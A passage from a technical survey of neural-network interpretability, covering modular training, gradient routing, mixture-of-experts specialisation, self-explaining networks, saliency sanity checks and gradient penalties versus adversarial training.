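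After pruning, small image classifiers with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole picture, were no more grouped than their shuffled copies. Six large convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet were each more grouped than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, but sometimes by very little. VGG-16 scored 7.80 against an average of 8.21 for its copies, and ResNet-50 scored 4.125 against 4.185.

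### Training for a lower cut

Filan and colleagues also trained networks to be more modular. The normalised cut is awkward to use in a training loss because it depends on a choice of groups, so they instead penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the connection strengths. The k-th smallest eigenvalue is close to zero when the network nearly separates into k pieces. After every training step, they rescaled each neuron so that its incoming weights and offset had a fixed norm, because otherwise the penalty would encourage rescaling that doesn't make the network more modular.

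They tested the penalty on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. In pruned networks, it lowered the average score from 7.11 to 5.51, and the share of networks that scored better than all their shuffled copies rose from four in ten to seven in ten. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, which means errors rose by more than half. The average for shuffled copies also fell, from 7.43 to 6.31, which accounts for about 70% of the improvement. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the trained networks (8.93) were less grouped than their shuffled copies (8.14). The penalty had made the weights more uneven without arranging them into groups.

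A method that needs less computation worked better on fully connected networks. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten labels, then strengthened the connections between neurons with the same label and weakened the others. After ordinary training on digits and pruning, the networks scored 5.75 instead of 8.88, with no loss of accuracy. The grouping partly reflects the random labels, so again a low score doesn't show that the groups have different functions. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

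### When a group does one job

The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes grouped connections from functional specialisation, in which a part of the network does a particular job. Neurons can do the same job without being connected to each other.

*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) groups neurons by their correlations with every input and output, repeatedly merging the most similar groups. In a digit classifier, one group responded to dark pixels in the shape of a 6, and its activity correlated positively with the answer "6" and negatively with "7". The method needs no special training, but it returns groups for any network, and a correlation with an answer doesn't show that the group helps produce it. Watanabe also notes that the groups become harder to draw in larger networks, since one group may contain neurons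 from distant layers.

Filan and colleagues tested whether a network's wiring reflects its subtasks by choosing tasks that divide naturally. They trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, so that a network could process each half separately and combine the results. The pruned networks scored 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the task was to name it, the gap was much smaller (8.92 against 9.04). This fits the idea that separate subtasks produce separate groups of neurons, but the score is computed only from weights, so whether each group handled one half remains unconfirmed.

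A further experiment gave evidence against the idea that groups form because different kinds of input need different processing. If they did, a network trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines should be more grouped than a network trained on either alone. The network trained on both scored 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone.

### Brain-inspired modular training

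Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, tried to make modules visible in a drawing of the network. In a brain, a long connection takes more energy and space than a short one, whereas an ordinary network has no distances. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position and charges for the length of its connections:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ |w| · d

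Here d is the distance between the two neurons that the weight w connects, measured as the gap between their layers plus the sideways distance. The penalty has a similar term for the offsets. If the layers are 0.5 apart, a weight of 2 between neurons directly above each other adds 1 to the penalty. If the neurons are also 1.5 apart sideways, it adds 4. When sideways distance doesn't count, the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty.

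Gradient descent can change weights but not positions, so it may get stuck with a useful connection that happens to be long. At regular intervals, the method therefore takes the neurons with the largest total weight and swaps each one's position with that of whichever neuron in the same layer reduces the penalty most. A swap changes neither the network's outputs nor its connections, so any fall in the penalty that comes from swaps is not evidence of modularity. Swaps still affect later training, because connections between neurons that are close together are penalized less.

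Networks trained on several small tasks developed modules. One network trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ split into two separate networks, each using only the inputs in its formula. In another, trained to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), one layer was left with a single active neuron, which closely tracked the sum under the square root. A network that learned to combine rearrangements of four objects kept nine active input neurons, one of which was positive for even rearrangements and negative for odd ones.

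The drawing of the network trained on addition modulo 59 was misleading. It showed three separate branches, which suggests that each does a separate job. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues think the branches work like voters, correcting one another's errors, so none of them can be understood on its own.

The drawings also depend on chance. When Liu and colleagues changed the starting weights by about a millionth, the modules stayed in roughly the same places, but the later layers connected them quite differently. Modular training caused a modest loss of accuracy in digit recognition, from 98.5% to 98.0%. In one formula task it raised the error elevenfold, though from a very low level.

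All of these networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours. The closest to a language model was a transformer with two layers and 32 numbers per token. It had to infer the slope of a line from one example. Several of its neurons tracked the slope, but none determined it alone. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems.

### Checking modules by disabling them

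*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied the method to agents that learn by trial and error to move around a small grid. An agent receives the positions of objects relative to itself and chooses a direction. In one task, it must reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. Other tasks add a third dimension or require the agent to fetch the correct one of two keys.

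They changed the penalty to the logarithm of 1 plus a distance-weighted term. Under L1, two weights of 1 incur the same penalty as one weight of 2. At an effective distance of 1, the logarithmic penalty is 2 · ln 2 ≈ 1.39 for the pair and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the single weight, so it pushes training more strongly towards removing connections. They also automated the search for modules, merging neighbouring groups as long as this improved a combined score. The score is higher for groups that have few outside connections and whose neurons are active at the same time.

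Each resulting module controlled movement along one axis. Soligo and colleagues checked this by disabling a module, setting all its parameters to −50, and counting the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes. In the three-dimensional task, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key task with a strong penalty, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less independent: disabling one reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

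This is better evidence than a drawing because it tests what each module does. At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the tasks were easy to divide because the inputs and actions were already sorted by axis. On the video game Pong, the same training produced a single module. It was still sparse enough to reveal that the agent relied heavily on the opponent's position and would fail against an opponent with a different strategy.

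### Gradient routing

A researcher can also decide in advance what each module should learn. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024) by controlling which neurons each training example can change. Each example has a mask, a list of numbers that multiply the gradient as it passes back through chosen parts of the network. In most of their applications, the numbers are 1, which lets the gradient through, or 0, which blocks it.

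Let h be a neuron's activation and m its mask. The method can be written as

h → m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h, but training treats it as a constant. The right-hand side always equals h, so the network's output doesn't change. Its slope with respect to h is m, so a mask of 0 blocks learning through that neuron.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for English and one for French, and on a French sentence the gradients of the loss with respect to their activations are 0.3 and −0.2. Multiplying by the mask (0, 1) gives 0 and −0.2. Training on the sentence then updates the French neuron's incoming weights but not the English neuron's. This works with any gradient-based optimiser and doesn't require a mask at every connection or for every example.

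In gradient routing, the researcher's labels specify each module's intended job, information that a penalty on wiring lacks. Locatello and colleagues proved for disentangled models that independence alone can't single out the factors a person has in mind. But gradient routing requires someone to define both the sets of data and the sets of parameters, as Soligo and colleagues point out, so it can't reveal a division that nobody thought of.

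A mask also controls only which neurons learn from certain data, so the French sentence still passes through the English neuron. If that neuron has learned something useful in both languages, such as how to close a quotation, later layers can use its output for French too. Even when a module is trained on exactly the data its label describes, other modules may therefore help process that data. Ablation can test for this, since removing the French module should harm performance on French much more than on English. A natural null baseline is a network trained with documents assigned to modules at random, because gradient routing can impose a meaningless division as easily as a meaningful one.

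### Mixtures of experts and their routers

Modularity is already common in large language models, mainly for efficiency. In a mixture of experts, a layer has many feed-forward sub-networks, called experts, but processes each token with only a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes this as the dominant choice for scaling language models, because a model can have many parameters while using only a fraction of them on any token.

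A small network called the router scores every expert for the current token. Suppose it gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A softmax turns these into shares of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the layer uses two experts per token, it keeps the top two, and many models then rescale their shares to add up to one:

output = 0.73 · E₁(x) + 0.27 · E₂(x)

A hard constraint makes the other two experts contribute exactly zero, so a reader can rule them out for this token in this layer without further analysis.

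Without further pressure, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then improve faster and attract still more tokens. Developers commonly counter this with a load-balancing penalty such as

N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average share the router gives it. With four experts in equal use, the penalty is 4 · 4 · (¼ · ¼) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with full confidence, it is 4.

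Using experts equally doesn't ensure that each one specialises in a topic. With two experts and a text that is half French and half computer code, the penalty is 1 whether the router sends French to one expert and code to the other or sends every token to an expert at random. The penalty can also discourage a division by topic. If 90% of the text is English and 10% is French, one expert per language gives 2 · (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.64, while splitting each language evenly between the experts gives 1. Gao and colleagues observe in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that developers typically optimise routers for balance and not for meaning.

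### What experts specialise in

Some researchers have found experts for broad subjects such as biology or code, while others have found that routing mostly follows individual tokens and grammar. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation for these conflicting findings in the neurons inside the experts. They studied six models with about 7 to 35 billion parameters, on text that included chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

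For each kind of text, the researchers ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output, which depends on the neuron's activation, its outgoing weights and the share the router assigns to its expert. They then compared the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24% and random sets would share about 6%.

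These neurons were unevenly spread across experts. On average, 28–40% of the selected neurons were selected for exactly one kind of text. For a given kind of text, 13–23% of experts held significantly more than their share of these single-kind neurons, and together they held 66–83% of them. On new text, those experts received a larger share of tokens from their own kind of text than from the others, by 4–26 percentage points depending on the model. An expert therefore tends to be used more for certain subjects while also being used for others, which helps explain why both sides of the debate found evidence.

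Part of this pattern comes from routing alone, because the ranking includes the router's share. Across experts, the median correlation between holding a subject's neurons and receiving its tokens was 0.37–0.67. It fell to 0.16–0.38 after Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert was used. Neurons that seem specific to a subject may also partly reflect the format of the task. Multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons, and code appeared only in free-form tasks.

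During pre-training, the ranking of neurons by importance kept shifting between checkpoints even when the ranking of experts looked stable. Later training, which turns a model into an assistant, left the neuron ranking almost unchanged, with a median correlation above 0.99 between successive checkpoints. A description of an expert made midway through pre-training may therefore no longer fit the neurons that matter in that expert at the end.

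Herbst and colleagues argue that experts should be described by the narrow tasks they carry out, rather than by subject or token. They had one language model label hundreds of experts from example texts, and another test the labels on new examples. They chose the examples by how much an expert's output affected the model, because a router can select an expert that then adds almost nothing. One expert works only on LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, but "closing brackets in LaTeX" describes it better than "LaTeX" does.

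*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also finds narrow roles, using sparse autoencoders to label all 128 experts in one layer. GPT-5.5 sorted the labels into eleven areas of very unequal size. Computing had 28 experts, and mathematics and reasoning had 20. Another 36 were in areas that are not subjects, such as the form of the text or the names in it. Of the 20 pairs of experts with the most similar features, 19 were in the same area, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. This overlap supports the sorting, but it doesn't test whether an expert does what its label describes.

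### Are neurons inside experts easier to read?

An expert receives only some of the tokens, so its neurons may be less likely to respond to unrelated things. Herbst and colleagues tested this on 12 models with 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they took the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it, then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. The number of neurons the classifier needs to be accurate shows how widely the concept is spread, from one neuron that tracks it closely to dozens.

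Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, which ordinary dense models struggled to do. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion per token, did better than a dense model of the same family that uses all 7 billion. The advantage grew as models used a smaller fraction of their experts. For example, Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

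The method may account for part of this advantage. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert in any layer of a mixture. A mixture with 16 layers of 64 experts has 1,024 candidates, while a dense model with 32 layers has 32. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. An expert that receives an eighth of the 5,000 tokens gets about 625, and about 156 of those, a quarter, are used for testing. If the same test tokens are used both to select the best expert and to score it, the best result from a thousand small tests will be high partly by chance. Models with sparser routing often have more experts and fewer tokens for each, so this effect would also grow with sparsity.

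The router can also make the test easier. The score was F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are right. On a balanced set, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens the router sends to an expert have the concept, the same classifier scores 0.95. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. Probing an untrained mixture of experts in the same way would show how much of the gap comes from filtering and selection.

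Even a real advantage would apply only to tokens that reach the expert. A neuron may respond to a single thing because the router sends the other tokens that would activate it to different experts. That is still useful to a reader, but a full explanation has to cover both what activates the neuron and how the router selects tokens.

### Experts designed to be read

Some designs try to make experts readable from the start. The survey by Gao and colleagues groups them into three approaches:

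- Simpler experts. MoE-X uses ReLU inside each expert so that more of its neurons are exactly zero. Other designs replace each expert with a small linear adjustment, which is easier to analyse.
- Many more experts. MONET and MxD build hundreds of thousands of tiny experts per layer from a much smaller set of stored parameters, in the hope that each will handle one feature.
- Routers with assigned roles. Apollo-MoE organises its experts by language family, and other designs tell the router which task the text belongs to.

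A network can have so many experts because they share parts. If every expert combines one of 500 first halves with one of 500 second halves, 1,000 stored halves make 250,000 experts. Editing one half changes 500 experts, so they are not fully separate modules. Gao and colleagues also warn that designs with so many experts are more sensitive to poor balance in training and may leave many experts almost unused.

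Assigning roles to experts combines the advantages of labels and routing. With gradient routing, French text still passes through the neurons meant for English, but a router that strictly follows the labels sends no French text to the English experts. The two languages can still mix in attention and in any layer that all tokens share.

The survey reports that most models designed for readability have been evaluated only at small or moderate scale. Zhou and colleagues studied models with up to 35 billion parameters, but these were ordinary mixtures of experts that were not trained to have readable parts.

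### Which forms carry over to large models

Penalties on connection patterns have the weakest case at scale. The largest networks trained with them here are far smaller than any useful language model, and transformers have a problem that simple layered networks don't. Rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves the outputs unchanged but can change the normalised cut. In the earlier example of a neuron that writes (1, 0) and another that reads with weights (0, 1), the wiring falls into two separate pieces, so the cut is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron connects to both numbers with strength 0.71. Even the best division into two groups then has half of each group's volume leaving it, so the normalised cut is 1. A high score on an ordinary transformer may therefore reflect the axes of its residual stream rather than how its parts interact. A penalty applied during training would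 favour some axes over others, as a limit on L0 does, but no experiment has yet shown that the resulting groups would have recognisable functions in a large model.

Gradient routing has no comparable obstacle, because a mask works the same way in a network of any size and rotation doesn't affect which data a module learned from. It is still uncertain how completely a module contains the ability it is labeled with, and researchers would have to measure this by ablation in each model.

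Routing built into the architecture has the strongest guarantee, since an expert that the router doesn't select has no effect on that token in that layer, even in the largest models. The guarantee covers which experts were involved, but not what they did. It also narrows the search less than it seems to, because a layer can select 8 of 128 experts in about 1.4 trillion ways, and a token passes through dozens of such layers. Reading a model expert by expert therefore depends on each expert keeping the same role whichever others are active, which neither the router nor the balancing penalty requires.

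## Training experiments that penalise unstable explanations

An analyst can ask why a network gave a particular answer without knowing what each part of it does. Similar cases, like the bank's two applicants, should get similar explanations. Researchers have trained networks for this in two ways. Some penalise mismatches between the model and its explanation, while others penalise outputs that change too quickly as the input changes, hoping this will also make the explanations more stable.

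### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from a linear model and let its coefficients depend on the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The hᵢ are a few concepts, which may be the raw inputs or features that another network learns. A neural network computes the coefficients θᵢ. The explanation for x is the list of concept values and their coefficients. A person reads this list like a linear model that holds only near x.

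They remark that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any deep network. Suppose f(x) = x₁x₂ and the concepts are the raw inputs. The coefficients (x₂, 0) attribute the whole output to x₁, while (0, x₁) attribute it to x₂, and both give the right output. To rule such cases out, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add λ times this penalty to the loss:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

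Here ∇f is the gradient of f, and Jₕ is the Jacobian of h, the table of each concept's slope with respect to each input. If the coefficients were constant, the two terms would be equal. When the concepts are the raw inputs, the penalty is ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖. At x = (3, 2) in the example, the gradient is (2, 3) and the first set of coefficients is (2, 0), so the penalty is 3.

The penalty did little harm to accuracy. On MNIST (handwritten digits), accuracy was 99.11% with λ = 0 and 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest setting. On COMPAS, a dataset of defendants and their reoffending risk scores from a commercial program, a self-explaining network reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for a logistic (linear) model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe a trade-off between stability and accuracy, but also found that the penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it reduced overfitting. They measured instability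 with the L(x) defined earlier, but divided by the change in h instead of x. Raising λ made explanations more stable on COMPAS and on breast-cancer data. For two defendants whose records differed only in race, the penalised model gave more consistent explanations.

Self-explaining networks were much more stable than seven methods that explain an already trained model. The comparison is not entirely fair when the network learns its own concepts, because multiplying every concept by 10 and dividing every coefficient by 10 leaves the outputs and the penalty unchanged but makes the measured instability 100 times smaller. This problem does not affect COMPAS, where the concepts are the raw inputs. The networks were small. On COMPAS, the hidden layers that computed the coefficients had 10, 5 and 5 neurons.

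### Zero penalty with unstable explanations

The penalty does not measure how quickly the coefficients change. This follows from a short derivation, not from an experiment. By the product rule, ∇f equals θᵀJₕ plus a term for the changing coefficients, so the penalty is

‖h₁(x)∇θ₁(x) + … + hₖ(x)∇θₖ(x)‖

This sum can be zero even when its terms are large, because they can cancel.

In a ReLU network without offsets, they cancel almost everywhere. Multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies every activation by c, so f(cx) = c·f(x). Differentiating with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives

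f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

This holds wherever the gradient exists. Any such network therefore becomes a self-explaining network with zero penalty if we set θ = ∇f and h(x) = x. For example, take f(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂):

| Input | Output | Explanation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 1.01) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1.01, 1.00) | 0.01 | (1, −1) | 0 |

The inputs are about 0.014 apart and the explanations about 1.41 apart, so the explanation changes 100 times as much as the input.

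If a network with smooth activations computes θ, it can only approximate this jump. We can replace the jump with a steep curve:

θ(x) = s((x₁ − x₂)/δ) · (1, −1), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

With δ = 0.001, the explanations at the two inputs match the table to three decimal places, and the penalty at each is about 0.0006. The penalty is noticeable only in a narrow strip around the line x₁ = x₂. Halving δ halves the width of the strip, which roughly halves the average penalty over spread-out data. It also makes the explanation change twice as fast inside the strip, so a less stable explanation can have a lower average penalty.

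An offset that depends on the input removes the last restriction. For any differentiable f, choosing θ = ∇f and an offset of f(x) − ∇f(x)·x makes the penalty exactly zero. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (3, 2), the coefficients are (2, 3), the offset is −6, and the output is 2·3 + 3·2 − 6 = 6. The penalty then fails the any-model test, much as an unrestricted alignment map does. It ensures that the coefficients match the local slopes, but not that they change slowly.

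The paper's formal definition of stability has a related gap. It limits how fast the explanation can change only within some neighbourhood of each input, and that neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small. For example, the input (1.00, 1.01) is about 0.007 from the line where the explanation jumps. Its instability is zero within a radius of 0.005 but 200 within a radius of 0.01. A stability constraint therefore needs to specify the size of the neighbourhood.

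Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability within a fixed radius, so their measure would detect this example. Their results suggest that training did not exploit the loophole in these small networks. A direct fix is to use the same measure in training, by searching within the radius for the input whose explanation differs most and penalising that difference.

### Stable explanations that ignore the model

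Fixing the radius does not exclude explanations unrelated to the model. A constant heat map is easy to spot, but an edge detector is harder to notice because its output looks like a plausible explanation, even though it marks the outlines in a photograph with no information about the classifier.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used randomisation to catch such cases. A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly matter to a prediction. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They then trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

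Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, gave almost the same map whatever the weights were. Even for a network trained on shuffled labels, its map marked most of the digit.

Two other methods multiply the gradient by the input or by the input's difference from a baseline. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, although the signs of the scores no longer agreed with those in the original map. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for explanations of the trained network.

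The fix is to require that an explanation change when the model does. But this test can mislead when a photograph contains only one object, because good explanations of two different models may both mark it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, so that the task determined which object mattered. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising a vision transformer's weights greatly changed its maps, and presents this as evidence that the maps show what the model uses. But the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and an incorrect explanation could depend on them too.

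A self-explaining network uses its coefficients to compute its output, so they cannot be independent of the model. This also gives them an advantage in a common test of faithfulness. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed a feature by setting its coefficient to zero and checked whether the drop in the predicted class's probability matched the feature's stated relevance. Removing feature i this way changes f by exactly θᵢhᵢ, so some agreement is guaranteed. In the x₁x₂ example, the coefficients (x₂, 0) agree perfectly with this test even though x₂ matters as much as x₁, an error that changing the input itself would reveal.

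### Changing the explanation without changing the predictions

An explanation can depend on the model and still reflect something that has no effect on its predictions. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can itself be any function g(x) of the input:

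logitᵢ(x) → logitᵢ(x) + g(x)

∇logitᵢ(x) → ∇logitᵢ(x) + ∇g(x)

Suppose the logit for "cat" is 2x₁ and the logit for "dog" is x₂. Adding 10x₃ − 2x₁ to both gives 10x₃ for "cat" and x₂ − 2x₁ + 10x₃ for "dog". The difference is still 2x₁ − x₂, so every prediction stays the same. But the gradient of the "cat" logit now depends only on x₃, which might be a pixel in the background.

The same freedom can make any classifier's explanations perfectly stable. If we subtract the largest logit from every logit and then add a·x to each, where a is a fixed list of numbers, the predicted class always has the logit a·x. The gradient of that logit is a for every input. A stability penalty on this gradient therefore fails the equal-output test, because a network can satisfy the penalty without changing any prediction.

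Explaining a probability, the loss or the difference between two logits fixes this, since g cancels in all three. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how someone can exploit the loophole in methods like Grad-CAM by modifying a trained model without retraining it.

Gradients of the loss have a weaker version of the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Training can also produce misleading gradients. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes image classifiers that were trained to make their gradients match an arbitrary patch of pixels in the top left corner of every image, and were as accurate as ordinary classifiers. Their gradients would look very consistent across images while highlighting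 pixels that carry no information.

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend against using gradients of single logits as explanations. Where this is unavoidable, they recommend using them only on models trained with a penalty on gradient size or with score matching, which fits the gradients to the distribution of the data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 78.0% for an ordinary network, 76.6% with the gradient penalty and 72.2% with score matching. They tested explanations by blanking the pixels that each one ranked as least relevant and measuring how accurate the network remained. Gradients from the penalised models did better than the ordinary network's own gradients, even when the test was run on the ordinary network. A good score may therefore mostly reflect where the object is in the image, rather than how the network classifies it.

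### Penalising the function itself

A penalty on the slope of the loss avoids several of these loopholes, because it depends only on the predicted probabilities. Rescaling neurons or shifting all the logits together leaves it unchanged. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small image classifiers with this objective:

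loss(x) + λ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖²

The experiments tested whether the penalty made networks harder to fool and easier to understand. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a network give the wrong answer. Eleven people looked at altered images of digits and named the most and second most plausible labels, without knowing the original labels. The table shows how often they ranked the network's wrong answer first, and how often its mistake was reasonable, meaning they either gave that answer as one of their two labels or found the image unrecognisable.

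| Images | Training | Chose the wrong answer first | Mistake was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| House numbers | Gradient penalty | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The penalised networks' mistakes made more sense to people, but the study was small, and the differences in how reasonable people found the mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The participants also rated altered images, not explanations. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged the gradients only by eye and say they cannot make quantitative claims about them. With the penalty, each training step took slightly more than twice as long.

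This penalty applies only at the training inputs, so greater confidence can lower it on correctly classified inputs while making the function steeper between them. Let u be how far an input lies on the correct side of a two-class boundary, and let the difference between the logits be ku. The slope of the loss then has size k/(1 + eᵏᵘ). Raising k from 1 to 10 reduces the slope from 0.27 to 0.0005 at u = 1, but raises it from 0.5 to 5 at the boundary, where u = 0.

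Ross and Doshi-Velez saw a similar effect in networks trained by distillation, which made them extremely confident. The loss gradients became so small that a standard attack did not change the images. These networks looked robust, but examples made to fool other networks also fooled them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training sets the size of the neighbourhood explicitly. For each training input x, it searches for the change d that raises the loss most, subject to a limit ε, and then trains the network on the altered input:

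minimise the average over x of [ the largest loss(x + d) with every |dᵢ| ≤ ε ]

When each input feature can change by at most a small ε, the largest loss is approximately loss(x) + ε‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖₁, so a gradient penalty approximates adversarial training. Neither method constrains the explanation directly. In kernel models, one norm limits both the slope and the curvature, but in a network, a small ripple in the loss can change its gradient substantially while barely affecting robustness.

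Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training made gradients look far more meaningful. On photographs from nine groups of ImageNet classes, the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. The paper calls these experiments exploratory. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, another way of making classifiers robust, so it is not specific to adversarial training. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on pictures.

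In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured how closely the gradient of the correct class's logit followed the edges in each image. They used a Swin vision transformer and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the table, "under attack" means that an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its full range.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with edges |
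|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.56 |
| Edge penalty | 76.8% | 35.0% | 0.61 |

The last row comes from a penalty that trains gradients to align with the image's edges without limiting their size. It gave the highest correlation with edges but much less robustness than the other two penalties. Resembling edges is weak evidence that an explanation is good, since an edge detector would score even higher without using a model.

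How well the gradient penalty works also depends on the activation function. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, accuracy with the penalty was 16.9% using ReLU and 60.3% using GELU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave about 59% with either. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the low accuracy with ReLU to jumps in the network's gradient, which make the penalty hard to minimise.

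### Do the gradients mark what matters?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested gradients without relying on how they look:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the trained network's gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%.
3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

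A random ranking would score zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores, which rose with the size of the perturbations used in training. Part of this gain could come from the shape formed by the remaining pixels, because a new network may recognise an object from its outline alone.

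A second experiment avoided that problem by using images in which the relevant part was known. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in a randomly chosen half and a meaningless pattern in the other. Networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking the pattern almost never changed their answers. But the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

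When the digit was always in the top half, ordinary gradients marked it correctly. Shah and colleagues concluded that ordinary gradients also mark places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that this can happen in a simplified version of the task. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal could appear.

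These results are the best evidence here that a stability constraint can make explanations more accurate as well as more stable. They also show that passing the randomisation tests is not enough, since plain gradients passed those tests but failed this one. However, adversarial training produces a different network with more informative gradients rather than explaining an existing network.

### What robustness costs

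In the Swin experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7 percentage points and took 3.9 times as long per step as ordinary training. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and took about 2.5 times as long. In another comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, a publicly available robust ResNet-50 reached 64.0% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary one.

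Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain data, making a classifier robust to attack must reduce its accuracy. In their example, one feature matches the correct label 95% of the time and is hard to alter, while many others each give slight evidence. A classifier that averages the weak features can be more than 99% accurate, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting each feature a little. Any classifier with 99% accuracy on this data has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. The theorem does not establish that photographs have this structure, though it fits the accuracy losses seen in practice.

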